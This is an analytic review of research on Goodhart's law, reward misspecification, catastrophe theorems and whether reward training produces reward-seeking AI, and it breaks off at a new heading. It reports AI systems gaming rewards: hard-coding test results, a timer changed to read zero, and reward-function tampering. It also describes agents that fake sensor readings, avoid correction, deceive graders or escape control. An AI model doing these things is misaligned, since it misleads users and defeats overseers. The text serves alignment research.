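Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy lowers the true reward. They built small environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states, and made proxies by blending each true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. They then computed policies for each proxy at increasing optimisation pressure, up to nearly perfect optimisation. The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and in the rest it was highest under the strongest optimisation.

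This figure depends on the method used to generate the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail. But it does show that a nearly perfect optimiser of an imperfect reward doesn't always end up worse than a weaker optimiser.

They explain this geometrically, treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible points fill a region with flat walls, and a reward is a direction in which the agent tries to get as far as possible.

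A walker who wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east gets further north with every step on open ground. If the walker then meets a wall running from west-north-west to east-south-east, they can only get further in the compass's direction by following the wall east-south-east, which takes them south. If the compass had been only 10 degrees off, the walker would have turned the other way along the wall and kept moving north. Whether the true reward (north) falls therefore depends on the angle between it and the proxy (the compass direction), and on the walls, which come from the environment. Stronger optimisation runs into more walls, and each new turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so a fall becomes more likely.

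Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop optimising. If θ is the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward, optimisation should stop once the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its rate on open ground. For the compass that is 45 degrees off, the threshold is 71% of the open-ground rate. Following the wall gains only 38%, so the walker stops at the wall. For the compass that is 10 degrees off, the threshold is 17% and following the wall gains 22%, so the walker continues.

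If θ really is an upper limit and the optimiser follows the steepest path, the rule ensures that the true reward never falls. In the experiments it prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation whenever the true reward might fall, even if it wouldn't have. The rule also requires developers to know θ. If they underestimate it, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule.

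### A penalty with a guarantee

Developers could also let optimisation run to the end but penalise the agent for straying from a trusted policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show which kind of penalty comes with a guarantee. They start with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that gives less true reward than the base policy.

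Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 2. If χ² is 6.25, the true reward has risen by at least 0.625. If χ² is 16, the bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen.

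KL divergence, the usual penalty, grows with the logarithm of how many times more often the new policy does something, whereas chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. This closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found. Their kind of policy, under which a one-in-a-billion score happens 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of about 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. Raising the score threshold from a thousand to a million shrinks the KL divergence but increases the chi-squared divergence to about 100 million.

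The other difference is that the penalty applies to the situations the agent brings about as well as to its actions. In one of their simulations, an agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy puts too much weight on the drug's cost. If the agent gives slightly less insulin each time, its actions stay almost identical to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty on actions alone fails to guarantee a minimum true reward in general. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

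They trained agents in several environments. The table shows the true reward in three of them, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
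| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The chi-squared penalty recovers most of the possible improvement for glucose but little of it for the pandemic, so the quality of the proxy still matters. The results also somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, and a developer who knew only the proxy could not identify that strength.

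### When the agent creates new outcomes

All these distributions, correlations and angles describe a fixed set of possibilities. A capable agent can change that set, and then errors and true rewards are unlikely to stay independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a simple case. An algorithm recommends content to a user for 100 rounds, and the user's tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The developers choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a test that underestimates this drift. Across these versions, the test score and the user's real satisfaction correlate at 0.8. But the version with the highest test score, 61,099, has a real satisfaction score of only 986, while the highest real score of any version is 56,539.

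An agent that planned to mislead people could produce far larger errors than the algorithm in this simulation, which has no such plan. When Cohen's agent secures its camera, the same act creates the error and harms people, because the energy used to protect the false reading is no longer available to them. High error then coincides with low true reward, and this is the dependence that makes hard optimisation most harmful in the mathematical examples.

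This argument partly supports the claim that the reward's details are irrelevant. If the agent can cause grading errors itself, measuring the tail of the grader's errors on ordinary replies will not predict the outcome. But other details then matter instead, such as the highest score the grader can give and which acts can produce it.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They reason that the gap between what developers intend and what a system learns is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Their claim about the breaking point is persuasive for systems that change their environment, because tests on a fixed set of cases cannot cover what the system has yet to create. But their claim that the conditions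 are unlikely to be met does not follow from the theorems, which give examples of both good and bad outcomes without showing which are typical.

Laidlaw's guarantee still holds when new outcomes appear, but the penalty it relies on severely limits what the agent can do. If the base policy would never do something, any policy that does it has an infinite chi-squared divergence from the base policy, so the penalty rules it out. The agent could not seize its camera, but it also could not discover a treatment that the base policy had no chance of finding.

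## Does every fixed goal end in catastrophe when it is pursued well enough?

According to the theorems on tails and correlations, an imperfect reward can turn out well. However, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, March 2026) gives conditions under which a capable enough agent causes a catastrophe with virtually any reward that its designers fix in advance, whatever the tails of the reward's errors look like. This is the strongest formal version of the claim that all imperfect rewards end equally badly. To escape the result, designers have to put a certain amount of information about their preferences into the reward, so the difficulty of escaping it depends on how large that amount is.

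### Leaving things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) had earlier reached a similar conclusion by a simpler route. It describes a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward covers only some of them. Because resources are limited, the robot can always gain by diverting them from an attribute that its reward omits. If the robot ever stops making changes, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value.

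Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. A robot rewarded only for revenue and engagement can raise utility at first. If it brings all four attributes to 5, utility is 20, the highest possible. But the robot keeps increasing revenue and engagement until each is about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which reduces utility to 14.1.

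The loss is small because the omitted attributes cannot fall far. If one of them can fall far enough, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot will eventually push utility below any given level. The proof requires that moving far enough from the present state in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. So even in this model, the damage depends on which attributes the designers left out and how bad they can get.

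Designers might instead include every attribute and get only the trade-offs wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can also end badly. In its example, a restaurant agent is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but better ingredients mean fewer meals. Every efficient balance between the two is optimal under some reward that increases with both. Depending on the exchange rate the reward sets between meals and satisfaction, the agent could sacrifice satisfaction completely or give the owner exactly the restaurant they wanted.

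### Why an average outcome can be a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues model an outcome as the whole sequence of things the agent will observe, without dividing the world into attributes. The true reward gives each outcome a number no higher than 1. An objective is consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, regardless of which policy led to it. The agent maximises the expected proxy reward with full knowledge of its environment.

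They compare the result with two benchmarks. The first, V₀, is the expected true reward of the best uninformed policy, which is one chosen without learning anything specific about the environment or people's preferences. Simple or even random behaviour can achieve V₀. It is fairly high because people have spent a long time making the world suit them, and aimless behaviour mostly leaves the world as it is.

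The second benchmark, V̄, is the expected true reward when a fully capable agent optimises a reward that contains no information about what people want. This agent brings about whatever outcome scores highest on its reward. Most possible outcomes lack nearly everything people value, so V̄ is close to zero. A catastrophe is an expected true reward below some threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

Under this definition, an optimiser can cause a catastrophe even if its reward has no bias towards harm. When the optimiser in Aouad and colleagues' model ran out of information, it ended up with an average reply, which was no worse than before. Here it ends up with an average possible future, which is far worse than the present.

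A follow-up from November, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), measures catastrophe by degree. It compares deploying an agent with not deploying it, and with a very simple sequence of states that is unrelated to human preferences. In a small grid world where people gradually move towards a square they like, not deploying the agent is worth about 7.8 and the simple sequence is worth 0. An agent that achieves only 3.9 has therefore undone half of the benefit. Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the good position people had already reached and 3.7 from the further progress they would have made.

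### How much information a safe reward needs

The main theorem of the March paper gives a lower limit on how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain if the agent is to reach the threshold:

information ≥ D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) / p.

D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. If the coins land heads with probabilities a and b, D is a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) bits. Here b is V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises an uninformed reward. The σ̄/2 term allows for outcomes with negative rewards.

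The other quantity, p, is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could produce it, averaged over all the environments the designers think possible.

A toy case shows why the formula divides by p. Suppose one outcome in 1,024 is safe. Each bit of information can halve the list of candidates, so ten bits are enough to point to a safe outcome. But the designers don't know which outcomes the agent can reach. If each is attainable with a probability of one in 1,000, the agent must go through about 1,000 safe outcomes on average before it finds one it can reach. The designers therefore must supply a contingency plan of about 1,000 safe outcomes, which takes about 10,000 bits.

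The proof treats the reward itself as this plan. Imagine ranking all outcomes by their proxy reward. On average, no single outcome can occur with a probability above p, so the agent's expected true reward cannot be higher than the average of the top 1/p places in the ranking. Without information about people's preferences, those places would be worth no more on average than any others. Raising their average to V† takes at least D bits for each of the 1/p places. (The proof first replaces each proxy score with the expected true reward given the proxy. This adds no information and cannot make the agent do worse.)

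If the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline term V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is 0.5 log₂(50) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. For an attainability of one in a million, we multiply by a million and get about 2.3 million bits, less than a third of a megabyte.

This is a manageable amount of information, since many photographs take up more space. One comparison between two replies gives at most one bit, so designers who relied only on comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them. That is about eight times as many as Aouad and colleagues used in their largest test, but a big company could collect them. A reward model built on a language model can also use what that model learned about people from its training text.

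The requirement becomes prohibitive only with much smaller probabilities.

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information, baseline term 0.01 | Minimum information, baseline term 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.3 bits | 165 bits |
| One in a million | 0.29 megabytes | 21 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 0.29 gigabytes | 21 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.29 terabytes | 21 terabytes |

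The requirement depends much more on attainability than on the baseline. Making outcomes a thousand times less attainable multiplies it by a thousand, whereas making the baseline term a thousand times smaller adds only about five bits per outcome.

### The coding agent

Marklund and colleagues expect very small probabilities in practice. For the coding agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, incoming data, and logs from testing and use. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes. Any one record is also very unlikely to be attainable, so the contingency plan might have to contain millions or billions of records, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes.

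The figure of terabytes per outcome is doubtful because the formula depends on how many bits are needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than are needed to describe it in full. If one record in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to pick out a safe one, however long the records are. For D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 10 to the power of minus 4.8 trillion.

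Safe outcomes could still be extremely rare. The follow-up paper gives the example of a world in the block-building game Minecraft with a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 types of block. A random arrangement almost certainly contains no buildings. Specifying a city of a million blocks and leaving the other cells free takes about 1.1 megabytes. If only worlds with that city were safe, and each had an attainability of one in a million, the theorem would require several hundred gigabytes.

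So Marklund and colleagues may be right that the requirement can be enormous, but in the Minecraft case it is enormous only because the designers have to describe the city separately for each of a million possible worlds. Designers who could tell the agent once what a good city looks like would avoid most of this work.

### When one preference covers many outcomes

The theorem rules this out by assuming that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one future is a disaster gives the agent no information about another future that differs only by one line of a log.

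The assumption can make the requirement far larger than necessary. Suppose the agent's record includes 20 coin tosses that it can neither influence nor predict. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences of tosses, so no complete record can have an attainability above about one in a million. With the threshold and baseline from the worked example, the theorem then requires 2.4 million bits, even though the designers would only have to tell the agent to ignore the coins if nobody cares how they land.

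A second theorem partly fixes this problem. It assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same true reward and different groups have independent rewards. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. In the coin example, all the records that differ only in the tosses can form one group. If the agent can always bring about some member of that group, the requirement falls from 2.4 million bits to 2.3 bits.

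Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping is unlikely to help much in practice. They consider environments without chance, where each outcome is either attainable or not, and suggest that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same environments, the group is no easier to attain than any one of them. This is plausible for large differences. If the company can't become profitable next year, it probably can't become slightly more profitable than that either.

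It is much less plausible for incidental details. Even if the coin tosses are fixed in advance, exactly one of the million sequences is attainable in any given environment, so the group as a whole is always attainable. Software logs contain many such details, like the exact second each user signs in. The amount of information the designers need therefore depends on how much of each outcome people care about, which the theorem does not determine.

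The independence assumption also implies that outcomes contain no signs of their own value, although ordinary outcomes contain many. For example, customers thank a company when its software works, so even a simple reward for thanks would contain a lot of information about which outcomes are good. But a strong optimiser might forge the thanks, just as Cohen's agent holds a piece of paper up to its camera. The assumption is therefore most credible for the strange futures that only a very capable agent could create, where the usual signs no longer indicate value.

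Supplying enough information does not guarantee safety either. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. A reward could match these values on the first three settings but give the crash a value of 1, and an agent that optimised this reward would crash the trains. They prove that such rewards can pass even very strict tests of accuracy, but note that this does not show how likely training is to produce one.

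A more natural mistake is to reward something that is useful only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a simple example in which the optimised policy does badly if the reward even slightly confuses what people want as a means with what they want for its own sake. For instance, a company might reward its coding agent for the number of automated tests it writes, because tests help to catch bugs. A strong optimiser might then fill the company's servers with tests.

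### Weaker agents and revisable goals

The main theorem also assumes that the agent optimises fully. With less pressure, even a reward that contains very little information can be useful, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. They start with all the uninformed policies that looked equally good beforehand, and let the agent shift towards the ones with higher proxy reward, subject to a KL penalty. If some of these policies may really be better than others, then for any positive amount of information there is a proxy and a level of pressure at which the agent does better than V₀.

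Suppose there are two such policies, worth 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy has a 60% chance of ranking the better one higher. An agent that chooses between them at random gets 0.5 on average. One that picks the higher-ranked policy 55% of the time gets 0.502. The gain is tiny, but the agent never leaves the policies that looked safe to begin with. The theorem proves only that some gain is possible, not how large it will be or when designers should stop.

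Designers can also keep revising the reward while the agent works. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent could get feedback on its actions, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn from its surroundings what people want. The designers would then not have to plan for every future in advance, because they could wait to see which ones become attainable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revising the reward can work in their model. At the start, resources spent on revenue or engagement are worth far more to the website than the same resources spent on diversity or well-being, so rewarding the first two raises utility. When all four attributes reach 5, no further trade is worthwhile, and the designers should switch the robot off. Revision works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and does not interfere with the revisions.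 The last condition is hard to guarantee for a strong optimiser. In the grid of rocks and diamonds that Everitt and colleagues studied, one agent avoided the user to keep its reward from being corrected.

Designers can also avoid the theorem by rewarding the agent partly for how it acts. An agent rewarded only for following the best uninformed policy would achieve V₀, even though its reward would contain no information about anyone's preferences. That reward is not consequentialist, because it depends on the policy as well as the outcome. The penalties that keep language models close to a trusted policy work the same way, but allow some deviation.

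Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but this claim is about what would happen if an agent fully optimised the objective. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a model that no longer changes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective, and they leave open when it might behave as though it were.

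### Different ruins

If all the assumptions hold and the designers supply too little information, the expected true reward falls below the threshold whichever proxy they chose. But this expectation is an average over everything the designers were uncertain about, so a particular reward can still turn out well by luck. An average of 0.4, for example, could mean a mediocre result every time, or a perfect result 40% of the time and ruin otherwise.

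Catastrophes can also look completely different from one another. Marklund and colleagues give two examples of very simple sequences of Minecraft worlds that are unrelated to what people want. In one, every cell holds a random block, and in the other, the whole world is air. Both would destroy a city that people had spent years building. Both are also far from the worst case, which for one imagined designer with a phobia is a city where every building looks like a giant spider. The threshold puts all three in the same category, even though the designer would much prefer empty air to the spiders.

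A catastrophe in this sense also need not threaten humanity. The theorem concerns only how good the outcome is for the designers, so it doesn't rely on the inference Thorstad disputes, that an agent that keeps its options open will pursue enough power to disempower everyone. For the coding agent, a catastrophe could mean losing the company's software while the rest of the world carries on.

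## Does training with reward make a system want reward?

The arguments about perfect optimisers start from an agent that already aims at its reward. Cohen's agent secures its camera because it is defined as a reward maximiser. A real system has whatever aims training gave it. If those aims don't include reward, a stronger system will pursue something else more effectively, and what it pursues will depend on how it was trained.

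### How a reward changes a network

Developers often train networks with policy-gradient methods, such as the algorithms REINFORCE and PPO. The network's parameters, written θ, determine the probability π(a|s) that it takes action a in situation s. After it acts, the grader returns a reward R, and the algorithm changes the parameters by

α × R × ∇ log π(a|s).

The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction of change that most quickly makes the chosen action more likely, and α is a small number that sets the step size. If an episode contains many actions, the algorithm adds up their gradients and multiplies the sum by the total reward. On average, these steps raise the expected reward.

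A simple example is a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers. Suppose the network has one parameter θ and pulls the left lever with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient is 1 − p after a left pull and −p after a right pull. α is 0.1, and θ starts at 0, so the network is equally likely to pull either lever at first. If it pulls left and earns 1, θ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the probability of pulling left rises to 51.2%. If it pulls right and earns 0, θ doesn't change.

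The reward is only a multiplier in the training algorithm. None of this network's inputs carry information about the reward, and the network has no aim of increasing it. It pulls left more often because left pulls were rewarded. A larger network performs many computations before each action, and the update tends to strengthen the ones that made the rewarded action more likely. These might include predictions of reward, but they don't have to.

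### Turner's case against reward-seeking

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that this process will not normally produce agents that prefer reward without pizza to pizza without reward. In one example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI's network is probably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so pressing the button strengthens routines such as "grab any rubbish in the middle of the picture". The AI may later learn what the button does, but Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a plan to get the button pressed.

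Training selects for high reward, but Turner points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy for its reward. In value iteration, for example, a program keeps a table of how valuable each state is and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually spread back to the agent's current location, and the agent would set off to get it. Turner replies that the conditions for such guarantees don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. A policy-gradient algorithm,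 by contrast, learns only from what the agent has done. Suppose a video game gives a million points for one exact sequence of 300 presses on two buttons. An agent that pressed them at random would find the sequence about once in 10⁹⁰ attempts, so in practice the million points would never affect its training.

A capable agent might even avoid such discoveries on purpose. In the comments on the essay, Turner imagines an agent that has learned to fetch raspberries, for a reward of 1 each, and comes to a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent understands its training, it can foresee that getting the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and fetch fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, replied that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the reward of 100, and would go for the blueberry. That follows if the agent ranks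 its plans by predicted reward, but an agent that ranks them by how many raspberries they yield would ignore the 100. The example doesn't show which kind of agent training produces.

Turner limited the claim in several ways. A note added in 2023 restricts the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of having the agent plan with a model of the world. Turner also expected intelligent agents to have some desire for reward, though a weaker one than their main goals. Training on a broad range of tasks might encourage thinking about reward, since this could help with both mazes and sonnets, whereas a routine for solving mazes helps only with mazes. Turner had not yet analysed what happens if developers start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

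### Cotra's argument from varied tasks

In the 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers. The company then rewards Alex for work on a broad range of tasks, from mathematics puzzles and strategy games to software and business advice, and bases much of the reward on human judgement. Cotra assumes that this training can produce an extremely powerful model, and that the company races to build one with only basic safety measures. To do the work well, Alex has to understand both people and machine learning, so it comes to understand how people score it.

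Whenever the graders are wrong, Alex can get more reward by working out what they will approve of than by being honest. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward for hiding this than for reporting it. Hiring better graders would change which mistakes Alex could exploit, but some would probably remain. Even if none did, honesty would only get as much reward as seeking approval.

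Suppose graders judge 98 of 100 answers correctly and prefer a false answer in the other two cases. A model that always tells the truth earns 98, while one that says whatever the graders prefer earns 100. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued similarly in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to earn more by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, unless the reward matches the task perfectly. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, added that a system trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which action people will rate highest. If nearly every task offers a small gain like this, the system doesn't need to find a rare sequence of 300 button presses by chance, which weakens the argument from exploration.

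But a model could also earn the last two points without any general interest in reward, by learning one habit for each of the graders' two mistakes and otherwise telling the truth. Cotra's argument is stronger when there are thousands of tasks and the graders make different mistakes on each, because one general strategy may then be easier to learn than thousands of habits. So the argument depends on the range of tasks as well as how hard the developers optimise.

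Wei Dai, also commenting on Turner's essay, suggested how an interest in reward might begin. Suppose the developers train an agent with reward and also show it the reward. A curious agent notices that its behaviour affects this number and considers trying to raise it. Even if it rejects the idea at first, a slight change to its network that made it accept the idea would increase its reward, so training pushes the network towards that change.

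Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped inspire the essay, replied that policy-gradient training cannot look ahead like this. An agent that never acts on the idea never gets the extra reward that would strengthen it. Pope is right about the algorithm, but agents usually act with some randomness, so one that is close to accepting the idea will sometimes try it. Turner added that useful habits can leave nothing for reward-seeking to improve. An agent that already grabs every lollipop it sees won't earn more by grabbing them for the sake of reward. But this holds only if the agent's habits already earn nearly all the available reward, which they don't in Cotra's scenario.

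Cotra does not think the danger depends on Alex wanting reward. Even if Alex ended up with a complicated mixture of other drives, it would probably still serve them better by escaping human control. Turner's objection does not refute this conclusion, but the conclusion depends on different goals leading to the same means, not on every strong system wanting its reward.

### Swapping the levers

Other critics accept Turner's account of the update but reject the conclusion. They argue that a policy-gradient algorithm can train a network that itself learns from reward.

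Suppose the left lever of the bandit always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever always gives 0. With a step size of 0.1, the one-parameter network needs about 1,100 pulls to reach a 99% probability of pulling left. The developers then stop training it and swap the rewards. The network still pulls left 99% of the time, so its average reward drops from 0.99 to 0.01 per pull and stays there. If training resumes, the network learns slowly, because only right pulls now give a reward and it pulls right just 1% of the time. It needs about another 1,100 pulls to return to choosing each lever half the time.

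A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, can do much better. The developers train it with the same kind of algorithm on a machine where the lever that gives reward keeps changing. At each step, they tell it which lever it last pulled and what reward it received. Always pulling left would earn only half the available reward, so training favours using each reward to work out which lever to pull. After training, a single reward of 0 makes the network switch levers, even though its parameters no longer change.

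If the levers are unreliable, the network needs more evidence. Suppose the better lever pays 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and past results make the odds 99 to 1 that left is better. A failure on the left is four times as likely if left is the worse lever, so each failure divides the odds by four. (This ignores the small chance of a swap between pulls.)

| Failures in a row on the left | Odds that left is the better lever |
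| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 to 1 |
| 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 2 | 6.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 to 1 |

The best response is to switch after four failures, and a well-trained recurrent network can learn to do roughly this. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained recurrent networks on randomly generated bandits and other small problems. A slow learning algorithm adjusted the parameters, and the trained network then ran its own fast learning algorithm in its memory. On new problems, it did nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with mathematical guarantees. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) studied such a network with a memory of only 48 units.

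A network that is shown its rewards does not necessarily learn to use them. If the same recurrent network had trained only on a machine whose left lever always gave reward, "always pull left" and "stay with the lever that gives reward" would have earned the same reward, so the reward would not have favoured the second rule. In this example, the training distribution determines whether the network learns to track reward or simply to pull left. This is evidence against the version of the irrelevance claim in which any kind of training produces the same motivation. The example also shows that varied training with the algorithms Turner's essay discusses can produce a reward-tracking system.

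It is less clear whether the recurrent network wants reward. Turner's test requires a choice between the reward and the completed task, but a bandit has no task apart from earning reward. The network chooses its pulls based on the number it receives as input. If someone fed it a 1 after every left pull, it would keep pulling left, whatever reward the machine actually gave. This supports Cohen's argument about agents that have to learn their goal from reward as they work. Language models mostly don't receive their rewards as input, though a coding agent that can run the tests that determine its score receives something close.

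### The coin at the end of the level

A similar ambiguity produced the agent that learned to run right instead of collecting a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave agents a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

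They also tested whether the agents were heading for the end wall by letting them pass through it. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The agents also had a critic, a component that learned to estimate future reward. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. So the critic had learned to value the wall, while the component that chose the actions had learned to go right.

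Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much better at pursuing it elsewhere. An agent that ignored the coin would lose less than 1% of its reward in such training if it missed about 41% of the randomly placed coins, as Armstrong's did. That small loss was apparently enough to change what the agents learned to pursue. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

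This supports Christiano's point that training can correct even a small mismatch between what an agent pursues and what earns reward. But training doesn't always do so. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a small area around the corner, the agents still relied on location, and stopped only when the area was quite large.

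If two goals earn the same reward, the network's biases can determine which one it learns. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour rather than the shape.

Results like these do not quite meet the challenge that Cotra sets in the appendix on Cold Takes. Cotra asks sceptics to take a model that can already recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach, for example, purple ones instead. That would show that training can miss a strategy that earns more reward. In the original coin levels, running right earned as much as seeking the coin, so there was no better-rewarded strategy for training to miss.

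The coin experiments also don't show that better training would have made the agents want reward. The agents trained with randomly placed coins pursued the coin, and no level made them choose between the coin and the reward. They were also small networks that learned the game from scratch, so they were very unlikely to have a concept of reward, which language models do have.

### Does cheating show that models want reward?

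By 2025, language models often cheated on tests, and people asked Turner whether this meant that reward was the optimisation target after all. Turner answered that December in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. It distinguishes specification gaming, such as writing the expected test results straight into a program, from attempts to raise the reward for its own sake, such as rewriting the reward function to return the largest possible number.

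Turner argues that nearly all the cheating seen so far is specification gaming, which the 2022 essay was not about. As evidence that models seldom go beyond this, Turner cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function. Claude changed it in well under 1% of trials. However, the experiment tests only for tampering, and a model that cares about reward could instead earn it by doing what the grader likes. Turner acknowledges that nobody knows how to detect such a model reliably. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might just mean that it wants to do well, or might be repeating how AIs talk in its training text.

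Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward optimisation more likely, for three reasons. First, Turner has withdrawn an earlier argument that a system would not know about reward early in training, when its main goals were forming. Language models have already read about reward before they receive any, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Second, models have also read that clever AIs chase reward, and may come to do the same. Third, Turner has found models easier to steer than expected, so developers could probably make one prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. Anthropic has since created a reward-seeking version of Claude on purpose, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*.

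But Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. A counterexample would have to choose reward without the completed task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by deceiving its grader. Its developers must also not have told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so. A model that always acted on its beliefs about the grader would not meet this demanding standard if it believed that the grader rewarded honest work. Turner's prediction could therefore come true even if reward-seekers, as Højmark and colleagues define them, were common.

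A reader commenting on the follow-up makes a better case against Turner's reassurance. The reader thinks that models like OpenAI's o3 really do try to "solve the task", and sometimes find new ways that training never rewarded. The solutions they aim for can be closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, and may include tampering with the tests. The reader doubts that o3 would take over its own reward mechanism, but expects that if this tendency grows, it will make reinforcement learning dangerous for similar reasons.

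Another reader mentions a model that had to make a program run faster and instead changed the timer to report zero. Someone else replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, and not part of it, so this was not tampering with the function. The distinction matters less to the users, who have a slow program either way, than to anyone predicting what the model would do elsewhere. If the model had learned only to make timers report zero, it could not use that trick on a task without a timer, whereas a model that wanted reward would look for another way to get it. To tell which kind of model they have, researchers need cases where the grader and some other guide to behaviour disagree. Researchers at OpenAI have created some by teaching a model that its grader prefers one style of code while an authority, such as its developer, prefers another.

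## Do different training runs lead to the same motivation?

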